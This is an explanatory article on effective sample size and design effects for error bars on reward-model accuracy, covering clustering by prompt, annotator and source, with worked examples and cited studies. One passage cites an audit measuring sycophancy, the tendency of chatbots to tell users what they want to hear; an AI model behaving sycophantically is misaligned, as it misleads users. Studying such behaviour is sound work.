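# Effective sample size in preference data: how shared prompts, annotators and sources affect the error bars on reward-model accuracy

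## Preference rows, reward-model accuracy and the usual error bar

Preference data are records of choices between two responses to the same prompt. Chatbot developers collect them because people find it far easier to pick the better of two responses than to write a good one or state a rule that separates good from bad. Developers use these records to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a numerical score meant to predict people's preferences. They then use the scores to train the chatbot, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Before relying on a reward model, developers test it on records not used in its training and usually report the result as a percentage, sometimes with an error bar.

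The width of that error bar depends on the number of records in the test set, and the usual calculation treats each record as independent. In practice, many records share a prompt, an annotator or a source, and a reward model that gets one of them wrong is more likely to get related records wrong too. A test set of 3,000 records may therefore give no more precision than a far smaller set of independent records. The size of that smaller set is called the effective sample size.

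### What a preference row holds

A preference row contains a prompt, two responses to it and a label marking which response the annotator preferred. The prompt may be a single question or a long conversation ending where the chatbot has to reply. The annotator may be a person or another language model.

A single preference label can combine several people's judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset built at Nvidia. Three to five people separately rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero option. The team discarded the pair if any annotator found neither response valid. Otherwise it kept the three ratings closest to one another, discarded the pair if those differed by more than two points, and rounded their average to a whole number. The dataset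 has 40,476 rows and more than 6,400 people took part, so each person judged roughly twenty to thirty of the surviving pairs on average.

Most developers then discard the strength of the preference and keep only its direction. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "chosen" response in such a row is only the better of the two shown, and often isn't a correct answer.

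Annotators can also judge the same pair differently on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged identical pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. Ten people are a small group, but the result suggests that some of the disagreement between a reward model and a label comes from inconsistent labeling.

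### Training and scoring a reward model

The standard way to train a reward model starts from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores that the reward model gives to two responses to the same prompt. The probability that an annotator prefers A is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

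The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent and a lead of two points about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the training rows.

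Testing is simpler. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, the first benchmark for reward models, and its scoring rule has become the common one. The reward model scores the chosen and rejected responses separately. A row counts as a win if the chosen response gets the higher score, however small the difference, and accuracy is the share of rows won. A model that guesses at random wins half the time.

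RewardBench has 2,985 rows in four core sections: 358 of ordinary chat, 456 of harder chat, 740 on safety and 1,431 on reasoning. The headline score is a weighted average of section scores, so a simple error bar applies to accuracy within a section or subset and needs adapting for the headline score.

Accuracy measures agreement with the recorded choices, and its practical ceiling can be well below 100 percent. Lambert and colleagues put that ceiling between 60 and 70 percent on several older sets of human preferences, because annotators disagree. RewardBench avoided much of this problem by using pairs in which one answer is verifiably better, but the best models soon scored so high that the benchmark was no longer useful. By 2025 the top scores had passed 95 percent, as Wang and colleagues noted when they chose a different benchmark.

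Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), shows the reward model four responses to each prompt. In most sections only one response is correct, so random guessing earns 25 percent. Each of these prompts still yields a single right-or-wrong outcome, which is all the usual error bar requires of the scoring.

### The naive standard error

Let Yᵢ equal 1 if the reward model agrees with the label on row i, and 0 if not. The measured accuracy over n rows is the mean of the Yᵢ. Suppose each of the n draws has the same probability p of producing a row on which the model and the label agree. The variance of each Yᵢ is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model is guessing, 0.16 at an accuracy of 80 percent and 0.0475 at 95 percent.

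The next step is to find the variance of the sum. For any set of outcomes, related or not,

Var(Y₁ + … + Yₙ) = Σ Var(Yᵢ) + Σ Cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ)

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different rows. The covariance of two rows is positive when success on one makes success on the other more likely, and zero when the two outcomes have nothing to do with each other. If every covariance is zero, the second sum vanishes and np(1 − p) remains. This is the one step that needs independence (strictly, it needs only the absence of correlation).

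Dividing a sum by n divides its variance by n², so the variance of the accuracy is p(1 − p)/n, and its square root is

naive standard error = √[p(1 − p)/n]

Since p is unknown, the analyst substitutes the measured accuracy. For a reasonably large n, the central limit theorem justifies a 95 percent confidence interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured accuracy. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving the interval's width takes four times as many rows.

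*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for tests of language models in general, on the condition that the questions are independent draws. Miller's examples of tests that fail this condition are reading-comprehension tests with several questions about one passage and multilingual tests that put the same question in many languages. RewardBench may also fail it. Its reasoning section has 164 coding rows in each of six programming languages. These rows come from HumanEvalPack, whose name includes that of HumanEval, a coding test that also has 164 questions. A row in Python and a row in Java may therefore pose the same problem.

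Reward-model papers often use the Wilson interval instead. It contains the values of p that are compatible with the measured share, so it is more reliable in small samples or when the share is near 0 or 100 percent. It also assumes that the rows are independent, which is safer to assume for some benchmarks than for others. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports Wilson intervals of about 3 points either way for tests of 767 to 1,074 rows, and describes the rows as "independent pairwise observations". Its table gives a single count for questions and users, which suggests one question per person, so the description is plausible at least for prompts and people.

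The assumption that rows are independent is much harder to accept for the legal benchmark in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026). The team started with 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. For each question, they made six versions of the supporting passages, some with the answer left out, and had four language models respond to every version. Comparing the four responses in pairs gave 3,600 comparisons, and 1,220 remained after the team dropped ties. That is about twelve rows per question, and all the labels are based on judgements from a single language model. The paper reports Wilson intervals for its accuracies, but the Wilson formula doesn't take the number of questions into account.

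### A test set of 3,000 rows

The arithmetic below uses a fictional test set of 3,000 rows, close to the size of RewardBench's core. There are 500 prompts, with 6 pairs of responses for each. Twenty-five annotators labeled 120 rows each. The rows come from 10 sources, such as earlier datasets or logs of a particular chatbot, with 300 rows from each source.

| Grouping | Number of groups | Rows in each group |
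|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 500 | 6 |
| Annotator | 25 | 120 |
| Source | 10 | 300 |

These proportions are plausible. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset with 5,386 rows from 2,243 prompts, or about 2.4 per prompt, and the legal benchmark has 12 per prompt, so six is within the range. For the dataset behind *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries made comparisons, and the median person made 67. The 821 judgements that survived checking in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from 87 people, an average of about 9.4 each. An annotator with 120 rows has done more than most of these people, though the five-country project had a long tail of people who did far more than its median.

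Suppose that a reward model agrees with the label on 2,400 of the 3,000 rows, an accuracy of 80 percent. The naive standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 3,000), or 0.0073, and 1.96 times that is 0.0143. The developer reports 80 percent, plus or minus 1.4 points, an interval from 78.6 to 81.4. The Wilson interval would move each end by about 0.04 of a point. With the same accuracy on 300 independent rows, the interval would be plus or minus 4.5 points, so the correct width depends heavily on whether the 3,000 rows amount to 3,000 independent pieces of evidence.

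The formula can go badly wrong. Suppose, as an extreme case, that someone copies every row ten times, so the file now has 30,000 rows. A typical reward model gives the same text the same score, so it gets all ten copies of a row right or all ten wrong, and its accuracy is still 80 percent. But the naive interval shrinks to plus or minus 0.45 points, even though no annotator has looked at a new pair and the developer knows no more about the reward model than before.

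The naive formula's error comes entirely from omitting the covariances. Two copies of the same row always have the same outcome, so their covariance equals the variance of one row, 0.16. The ten copies of each original row contribute ten variances and ninety covariances to the sum, each equal to 0.16, for a total of 16. The naive formula includes only the variances, which total 1.6. Over 3,000 original rows, the true variance of the sum is 48,000. Dividing by 30,000² and taking the square root gives 0.0073, the standard error of the original file. The ratio of the true variance to the naive one, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is ten, so the naive interval is too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

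Rows in real preference data partly resemble each other, in ways less obvious than exact duplication. Rows that share a prompt pose the same task, so a reward model that misjudges what the prompt asks for can get several of them wrong. Rows that share an annotator reflect that person's tastes and habits, which the reward model may match well or badly across all of them. Rows that share a source, such as one set of templates or one model that wrote the responses, may all contain the same quirk.

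In the fictional test set, the second sum in the variance formula has 3,000 × 2,999 terms, nearly nine million, one for each ordered pair of rows. Of these pairs, 15,000 share a prompt, 357,000 share an annotator and 897,000 share a source. With so many terms, even tiny covariances can matter. If the rows were independent, the variance of the sum would be 3,000 × 0.16, or 480. An average covariance of 0.001 between rows from the same source would add 897, nearly tripling the variance.

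## Effective sample size and correlation within groups

The fictional test set has nearly nine million covariances, too many to estimate individually. Survey statisticians simplify this by sorting rows into clusters, which are groups that share something, such as a prompt, an annotator or a source. They assume that all pairs of rows within a cluster are equally correlated and that rows in different clusters are uncorrelated. Under this assumption, the loss of precision depends on the size of the clusters and the correlation within them. Real test sets have several overlapping groupings, which take more work, so the arithmetic below handles one at a time.

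### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the correlation between the right-or-wrong outcomes of two rows from the same cluster. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p), so their outcomes have covariance ρp(1 − p). Ronald Fisher proposed an early version for paired measurements with no natural order, such as the weights of twins.

If ρ is 0, the outcome on one row doesn't help to predict the outcome on another. If ρ is 1, a reward model gets every row in a cluster right or every row wrong. With an accuracy of 80 percent and a ρ of 0.3 among rows that share a prompt, the probability of getting two such rows right is p² + ρp(1 − p), which is 0.64 + 0.048, or 0.688. A model that gets one row right then has an 86 percent chance (0.688/0.8) of getting another row with the same prompt right, compared with 56 percent if it got the first row wrong.

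The same number describes how much accuracy varies between clusters. Suppose each prompt j has its own difficulty, so that the reward model has probability pⱼ of being right on any row with that prompt, and the rows are otherwise independent. Then

ρ = Var(pⱼ) / [p(1 − p)]

If p is 0.8 and ρ is 0.3, the standard deviation of pⱼ is √0.048, or about 22 percentage points. A reward model like this is almost always right on some prompts and not much better than guessing on others.

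### The design effect

Suppose the n rows form J clusters of m rows each. A single cluster contributes m variances to the sum, each equal to p(1 − p). It also contains m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different rows, each with covariance ρp(1 − p). The variance of the number of correct rows in the cluster is therefore

mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)ρp(1 − p) = mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Rows in different clusters are uncorrelated, so the variances of the J clusters simply add up. Dividing the total by n² gives

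Var(accuracy) = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the naive variance, so the second is the design effect. Each row shares its cluster with m − 1 other rows, and each of those adds ρ to the design effect. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives the same expression for a language model that attempts one question many times.

Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

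effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, although statisticians had been computing similar ratios since the late nineteenth century. Survey researchers often interview several people in the same neighborhood because it costs less than traveling to addresses across the country. Neighbors tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview on a street adds less information than an interview somewhere new. Planners could use Kish's ratio to weigh that loss against the money saved.

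In the fictional test set, each of the 500 prompts has six rows. If ρ within prompts is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3, or 2.5, and the 3,000 rows are equivalent to 1,200 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.0073 to √(0.16/1,200), or 0.0115, so the developer should report 80 percent, plus or minus 2.3 points instead of 1.4. The formula is also correct for the file in which someone copied every row ten times, where m is 10 and ρ is 1, so the design effect is 10.

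The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but researchers have measured correlations of a similar order in other tests of language models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) audits Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It has 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt, with an intraclass correlation of 0.171. The design effect is 5.15 and the effective sample size about 1,716, so the audit's published intervals are roughly 2.3 times too narrow. Every main effect kept the same direction in an analysis that accounted for the clustering.

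Repeated runs of the same model can be almost entirely duplicates. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, runs each model 30 times on each of 225 short scenarios, at a setting where a model nearly always repeats its answer. Counting all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (close to √30). The benchmark's analysis avoids this by averaging the runs for each scenario and treating each scenario as one observation.

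### Clusters of unequal size

Prompts rarely have exactly the same number of rows. If cluster j has mⱼ rows, it contains mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) ordered pairs, and the same derivation gives

design effect = 1 + (m̃ − 1)ρ, where m̃ = Σmⱼ² / Σmⱼ

The quantity m̃ is the expected number of rows in a randomly chosen row's cluster, including that row. It equals the ordinary mean cluster size multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. Large clusters get more weight because they contain more pairs.

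Suppose half of the 500 prompts have two rows each and the other half have ten. The total is still 3,000 rows and the mean is still six per prompt, but m̃ is 26,000/3,000, or about 8.7. With ρ at 0.3, the design effect rises from 2.5 to 3.3 and the effective sample size drops from 1,200 to 909. Using the plain mean would understate the variance whenever ρ is positive.

In real data, m̃ can be much larger than the mean group size. Noonan (2026), in *The Exceedance Design Effect*, grouped 14,041 sentences from a language-processing dataset by source document. The documents had a mean of 14.84 sentences, but m̃ was 26.37.

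The formula also assumes that a cluster's size is unrelated to its outcomes. Noonan found that this assumption failed in a dataset of 25,028 partial solutions to 500 questions, where each solution had an estimated chance of leading to a correct answer. For a cutoff near the 90th percentile of those estimates, the formula gave an effective sample size of about 812, while repeatedly resampling whole questions gave about 1,300. Questions with more partial solutions tended to have lower estimates, which may explain the difference. The same could happen in preference data if developers collect extra comparisons on prompts where their models do poorly.

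### The ceiling on extra rows

Adding rows to existing clusters has rapidly diminishing returns. With J clusters of m rows each, the effective sample size is Jm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ], which approaches J/ρ as m grows. For 500 prompts and a ρ of 0.3, the limit is about 1,667.

| Rows per prompt | Total rows | Effective sample size | 95 percent interval at 80 percent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | ± 3.5 points |
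| 6 | 3,000 | 1,200 | ± 2.3 points |
| 12 | 6,000 | 1,395 | ± 2.1 points |
| 24 | 12,000 | 1,519 | ± 2.0 points |
| No limit | No limit | 1,667 | ± 1.9 points |

The extra rows make the estimate of accuracy on these 500 prompts more precise, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from having drawn these prompts instead of 500 others.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of judgments a study needs to reach a given effective sample size, treating all of them as one cluster. That number grows without limit as the target approaches 1/ρ. The same algebra works for many clusters. To get 1,600 effective rows from the 500 prompts, a developer would need 28,000 rows, or 56 per prompt. If the developer added new prompts instead, with six rows per prompt, 4,000 rows in total would be enough.

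The ceiling matters little if each prompt appears only once, because m is then 1 and the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* checked this on data from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots' answers to their own prompts. Prompts there rarely repeat, and allowing for correlation within prompts left the variance almost unchanged, with a median ratio of 1.000.

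At the opposite extreme, a model judges a single item many times. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven language models decide whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times per item. With the benchmark's standard instructions, ten verdicts on an item carried as much information as 1.12 to 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the highest correlation, the formula implies that going from ten verdicts to twenty would raise the figure from 1.116 to 1.123, and that no number of verdicts would raise it above 1.130, assuming the correlation stays the same as verdicts are added.

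### Small correlations in large clusters

The design effect depends on the product of m − 1 and ρ, so a correlation that would be harmless in groups of six rows can be serious in groups of 300. The variance doubles when ρ equals 1/(m − 1). The table below gives this value of ρ for each grouping in the fictional test set, and the standard deviation of accuracy between groups that would produce it when overall accuracy is 80 percent.

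| Grouping | Rows in each group | ρ that doubles the variance | Standard deviation of accuracy between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 6 | 0.20 | 18 points |
| Annotator | 120 | 0.0084 | 3.7 points |
| Source | 300 | 0.0033 | 2.3 points |

A reward model's accuracy could easily differ by a few points between sources, such as an older dataset and the logs of a new chatbot. If ρ within sources is 0.01, the design effect is 3.99, which reduces the effective sample size from 3,000 rows to about 752 and widens the interval to plus or minus 2.9 points. With ten sources at this ρ, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1,000, however many rows the developer collects from each.

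Differences of this size are also hard to see. Even if the reward model were equally accurate on every source, its measured accuracy on 300 rows would have a standard error of 2.3 points. If the true accuracies of ten sources varied by about that much, their measured accuracies would be only slightly more spread out than those of ten identical sources, so a quick look at per-source accuracy can't rule out a design effect of 2. Estimating ρ takes care, especially with few clusters.

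The largest clusters may be ones that no column in the data file identifies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions. The paper suggests that their choices may therefore be correlated, but describes this as an open empirical question. It also distinguishes correlation from bias. If fatigue pushes everyone's choices in the same direction, the recorded preferences shift by the same amount whether or not the annotators' errors are correlated. A large effective sample size does not rule out this bias, because it measures only the precision of an estimate.

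### Which correlation matters

ρ describes the outcomes that the analyst averages. For reward-model accuracy, those outcomes depend on the reward model as well as on the rows, so a ρ measured once and published with the dataset may not hold for another reward model.

Two reward models are each right on 2,400 rows of the fictional test set. The first gets every row right for 400 prompts and every row wrong for the other 100. Its ρ within prompts is 1, so it has 500 effective rows and an interval of plus or minus 3.5 points. The second makes 600 errors that are unrelated to the prompt, so its ρ is 0 and its interval is plus or minus 1.4 points. The first model's error bar should be about two and a half times as wide as the second's, even though both models have the same accuracy on the same rows and labels.

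ρ varies more between models on some tests than on others. Among the seven models that Zhang and Martinez compared on the same items with the same instructions, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.89, with no apparent relation to model size. The range was much narrower in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about maintaining industrial equipment that has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules. Across 30 models, the correlation within rules ranged from 0.872 to 0.914, so these models evidently succeed or fail on a whole rule at a time. The design effect was about 40, and accounting for this correlation widened the interval at 75 percent accuracy from plus or minus 1.2 points to plus or minus 7.5.

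Neither study measured reward models on preference data, but they show that a developer can't safely reuse ρ from one test on another, and can't always reuse one model's ρ for a different model.

#### Annotator agreement

Annotator agreement is a poor substitute for ρ, though it is more familiar in preference data. Suppose all 500 prompts in the test set have verifiable answers, and competent annotators agree perfectly on all six pairs for each prompt. A reward model could still make scattered mistakes, for instance because the wrong response in one pair is better formatted. If those mistakes are independent, ρ is 0 and the effective sample size is the full 3,000 rows. An analyst who used the agreement rate of 1 as ρ would get a design effect of 6 and an effective sample size of only 500.

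Now suppose that the six rows for each prompt hold six annotators' labels for a single pair of responses. Agreement is still perfect, but the reward model has only one pair to score, so it gets all six rows right or all six wrong. This makes ρ 1 and the design effect 6. Perfect agreement can therefore occur with either the lowest or the highest effective sample size in this example, and we can only tell which is correct from the reward model's outcomes.

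#### Ratings and scores

The correlation between numerical ratings can mislead in the same way. A reward model's margin on a row is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and accuracy uses only the sign of that margin. Two rows from the same prompt could have uncorrelated margins, yet the model could still tend to get both right or both wrong.

Noonan constructs an example of this with clusters of two, which can be applied to a reward model with 90 percent accuracy. If all margins are ranked from 0 to 1, the reward model is wrong on any row with a rank below 0.1. In half of the clusters, both rows have the same rank u. In the other half, one row has rank u and the other 1 − u. The positive correlation in the first half cancels the negative correlation in the second, so the ranks have zero correlation overall. But the reward model gets both rows wrong in 5 percent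 of clusters, compared with 1 percent if its errors were independent. The correlation between outcomes is therefore (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.44, and the design effect is 1.44.

A milder version of this appears in real data. Noonan ran a question-answering model on 11,873 reading-comprehension questions and grouped them by paragraph. Within paragraphs, the estimated correlation was −0.003 for the model's scores, which is effectively zero, and 0.064 for whether a score fell below the 90th percentile.

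#### Different statistics on the same rows

A test set's effective sample size can depend on which statistic is being estimated, even for one model. When Noonan sampled whole documents containing about 1,000 of the 14,041 sentences, the effective sample size was 217 for estimating a median and 621 for estimating a 95th percentile. A developer who reports both a reward model's accuracy and its average margin should therefore compute a separate design effect for each.

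Clustering can even help when comparing two models. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots mention individual people by name, has 2,400 responses, 20 to a prompt. The correlation within prompts is 0.258, which reduces the effective sample size for the main outcome to 407. But every model answered the same prompts, so comparing models removes the differences in prompt difficulty that affect them all equally. The confidence interval for that comparison should therefore be narrower, and applying the design effect would wrongly widen it.

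#### Negative correlation

Outcomes in a cluster can also be negatively correlated. Suppose two annotators disagree about a pair, and the file keeps both labels as separate rows. Any reward model that gives the two responses different scores agrees with exactly one of the two labels. With m = 2 and ρ = −1, the design effect is zero and the effective sample size is infinite. The variance is zero because accuracy on such rows is 50 percent in every sample, but these rows are useless for judging the reward model because every other such model would also get 50 percent.

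Milder negative correlation can arise when one response appears in several pairs. A reward model that overrates response B will tend to be right on rows where annotators chose B and wrong on rows where they rejected it. If this made ρ equal to −0.1 in clusters of six rows, the design effect would be 0.5, and the 3,000 rows would give the same precision as 6,000 independent ones. Since a variance can't be negative, ρ can't go below −1/(m − 1) for clusters of m rows, which is −0.2 for clusters of six. A small negative estimate of ρ often means only that the true correlation is close to zero.

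### Other uses of the name

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) use "effective sample size" in a different sense, as a heading for how a reward model's performance changes with the number of rows in its training set. They trained reward models of several sizes on four public preference datasets. On one of them, SafeRLHF, each doubling of the training set raised accuracy on held-out rows by 2.4 to 4.7 percent on average. More rows didn't always help on RewardBench, where 10,000 rows of SafeRLHF produced better results than 140,000 rows of the HH-RLHF dataset. These results concern how much a reward model learns from its training rows, not how precisely a set of test rows measures its accuracy.

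Survey statisticians use the same term for the precision lost through unequal weights. If row i has weight wᵢ, and the rows are independent with equal variances, a weighted average is as precise as a plain average of

(Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

rows. This formula also comes from Kish, who later combined it with the one for clusters. It matters for benchmarks that average the scores of sections of different sizes. If a developer gave RewardBench's four core sections equal weight, the 2,985 rows would be worth about 2,270 before any allowance for clustering, because each row in the small chat section would count four times as much as a row in the reasoning section.

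Effective sample size falls much further when researchers reweight old data to predict the behavior of a new system. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies systems that generate N responses and keep the one with the highest score. It estimates their performance by reweighting stored responses to 3,973 mathematics problems. The effective sample size fell to about 25 when N was 256, and to about 10 when N was 512, because only 0.5 percent of the problems still had any weight. The weights alone cause these low numbers, which would occur even if every problem were independent of the others.

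### Effective counts in binomial formulas

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the cluster formula to red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output. Test designers often write a modest number of templates and generate many prompts from each, so a model that resists one prompt is likely to resist others from the same template. Assuming a ρ of 0.1, which is illustrative rather than measured, the design effect is 1.9 with 10 prompts per template and 3.4 with 25. With 25, the effective sample size is about 29 percent of the number of prompts.

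Kaur also warns against treating the effective sample size as a real count. The design effect corrects a variance, but a binomial formula uses the whole distribution of the number of successes, so putting an effective count into it gives only a first approximation. Kaur recommends a model that includes the correlation directly, such as the beta-binomial, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution.

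When failures are rare, the effective sample size can give a substantially different bound from the beta-binomial model. Suppose a model produces no harmful output on 500 prompts from 20 templates, with 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation ρ of 0.1. If the prompts were independent, the tester could say with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate is below 0.6 percent. The effective sample size is 147, which raises the bound to 2.0 percent under the same formula. The beta-binomial model gives 1.2 percent, so the effective sample size raises the bound much too far in this case.

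The shortcut is much safer for a reward model with 80 percent accuracy on 500 prompts. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, requires only the variance, so an effective sample size of 1,200 gives the same interval as the full formula. The shortcut requires more caution when accuracy is close to 100 percent or the rows come from only a few clusters.

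## Which population the error bar refers to

Effective sample size only makes sense if the rows are a sample from something larger, but a published benchmark is a fixed list. Anyone who retests the same reward model on the fictional 3,000 rows will use the same prompts, responses and labels, and will probably find that it gets 2,400 right again. A critic could therefore object that the accuracy is exactly 80 percent, with no sampling error to correct.

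### The fixed-list objection

This objection holds only if the rows don't change, the reward model always gives the same text the same score, and the accuracy figure describes only those rows.

Most benchmarks keep the same rows until someone publishes a revised version. A typical reward model also gives the same scores on every run, but a language model that writes out a verdict may reach a different one the next time. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and randomness in the answers accounts for two thirds of the variance. Asking each question many times removes nearly all of the variance from randomness, leaving the third that comes from the choice of questions. For a reward model with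 fixed scores, all of the variance comes from the choice of rows, so its accuracy on a fixed list has no variance.

A reward model's accuracy figure is usually meant to describe more than the rows in the benchmark. Developers want to know how well the model will judge responses to prompts outside the benchmark, because they will use those prompts to train the chatbot.

The objection also rules out the naive error bar. If only these rows matter, the correct standard error is zero, so "plus or minus 1.4 points" is as wrong as any clustered interval. A reward model that gets 2,401 rows right would then certainly be better than one that gets 2,400, but hardly anyone would choose between models on that basis. A developer who reports an error bar for a reward model with fixed scores is making a claim about other rows, and should say which ones.

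*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions that resemble them. NIST's overview of the publication, *New Report*, illustrates the difference with GPQA-Diamond, a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and some pairs of language models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The usual formula gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but wider than necessary for benchmark accuracy.

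Sometimes only the fixed list of prompts matters. If a company requires every new reward model to rank the responses to 200 particular prompts correctly, it just needs to count the failures.

### Four targets for one dataset

The target population is the set of prompts, annotators and sources that the developer wants the accuracy figure to describe. Differences between groups, such as sources, add variance if the target population includes groups that are missing from the dataset. If a dataset has ten sources, the developer cares only about those ten, and new rows will come from them in the same proportions, then differences between sources add no uncertainty.

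To see how much the target matters, suppose that differences between prompts from the same source account for 29 percent of the variance of outcomes in the fictional test set, annotators for 1 percent, sources for 1 percent and individual rows for the remaining 69 percent. Two rows with the same prompt but different annotators then have a correlation of 0.3, as in the earlier example. If these effects are independent and the groups of each kind are equal in size, each effect adds its variance, divided by the number of prompts (500), annotators (25), sources (10) or rows (3,000), to the variance of the measured accuracy.

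| Target | Groupings that add variance | Effective sample size | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 3,000 rows | None | Not applicable | Exactly 80 percent |
| New prompts, same annotators and sources | Prompt | 1,235 | ± 2.2 points |
| New prompts and annotators, same sources | Prompt, annotator | 826 | ± 2.7 points |
| New prompts, annotators and sources | Prompt, annotator, source | 452 | ± 3.7 points |

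Variation between individual rows adds to the error bar for every target except the fixed list. Sources account for 1 percent of the variance in a single outcome but 45 percent of the variance in accuracy under the broadest target, because accuracy is averaged over only ten sources.

A developer might also ask whether a new panel of annotators would produce the same accuracy on the same prompts. The error bar should then reflect differences between annotators but not between prompts. Any interval for new annotators assumes that the current ones resemble a random draw from the people of interest. If all 25 work for one vendor, the interval applies to other people that vendor might hire, whose preferences may be quite different from those of the chatbot's users.

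### When to cluster

Economists face a similar problem with data on people grouped by state or county. Many of them use a clustered standard error, which allows outcomes within a cluster to be correlated, whenever it is noticeably larger than the ordinary one. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022) argue against this practice in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*. In their view, the need to cluster depends on how researchers drew the sample and assigned treatments, not just on whether outcomes are correlated within clusters.

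In their simplest example, a researcher estimates a population's average from a random sample of individuals. People in the same area may have similar outcomes, so clustering by area produces a larger standard error. But the researcher drew each person separately, so the ordinary formula is correct and the clustered interval is too wide, possibly by a lot.

Suppose a company has a log of one million rows, with 2,000 rows for each of 500 prompts, and draws 3,000 rows at random to test a reward model. The sample has about six rows per prompt. If accuracy is 80 percent and outcomes within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the naive interval of plus or minus 1.4 points is correct for accuracy on the whole log. Clustering by prompt gives about plus or minus 2.4 points, which is correct for accuracy on new prompts like these 500. Both intervals come from the same rows and outcomes, so the company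 has to choose between them by deciding whether it wants to know the model's accuracy on the log or on new prompts.

A simulation in the 2017 draft of the paper demonstrates this for the effect of a treatment. The simulated population has ten million members in 100 clusters. The treatment raises the outcome by one unit in half of the clusters and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, so its average effect is zero. Abadie and colleagues drew a random 1 percent of the population 10,000 times. Intervals from the ordinary standard error, about 0.007, contained the true average effect 95 percent of the time. The clustered standard error was about 0.051, and its intervals contained the true average effect every time because they were roughly seven times as wide as necessary. According to the draft, the clustered standard error would have been correct if the 100 clusters had been randomly selected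 from 1,000. Researchers can't tell from the sample whether those other 900 clusters exist.

There are also cases in between. Abadie and colleagues write q for the probability that a cluster enters the sample. Conventional clustered standard errors assume that q is close to zero, so that the sample contains a tiny fraction of the clusters of interest. Suppose instead that a company cares about exactly 1,000 prompts, chooses 500 of them at random and labels six pairs for each. If each prompt has many more possible pairs, the design effect is

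(1 − q)mρ + (1 − ρ)

where m is the number of rows per prompt. When q is zero, this equals the earlier formula, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here q is one half, so the design effect is 1.6 instead of 2.5 and the interval is plus or minus 1.8 points instead of 2.3.

Clustering also depends on how a developer assigns rows to annotators. Suppose the prompts and response pairs are fixed, and the developer wants to know how well a reward model agrees with 25 annotators as a group. If the developer assigns each row to a random annotator, each label comes from a separate draw. But if it gives all six rows for a prompt to the same random annotator, one draw determines who labels all six. The developer should then cluster by prompt, even though the prompts are fixed.

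### Hand-picked prompts

Miller assumes that a benchmark's questions come from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen population, which avoids the issue of how they were chosen. Any benchmark then contains a negligible share of that population, so q is effectively zero. When questions come in related groups, Miller assumes the groups are drawn independently and recommends clustered standard errors. Abadie and colleagues' framework would lead to the same recommendation for that population.

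Their framework also helps explain why Miller leaves out some groupings. MGSM, a test of grade-school mathematics, has 250 questions, each in ten languages, making 2,500 rows. Miller clusters these rows by question but not by language, although a model that reads one language badly could get many questions wrong in that language. Leaving out language is reasonable if the score describes performance in these ten languages. For a claim about languages in general, the ten would be a small sample, and the error bar would need to account for the differences between them.

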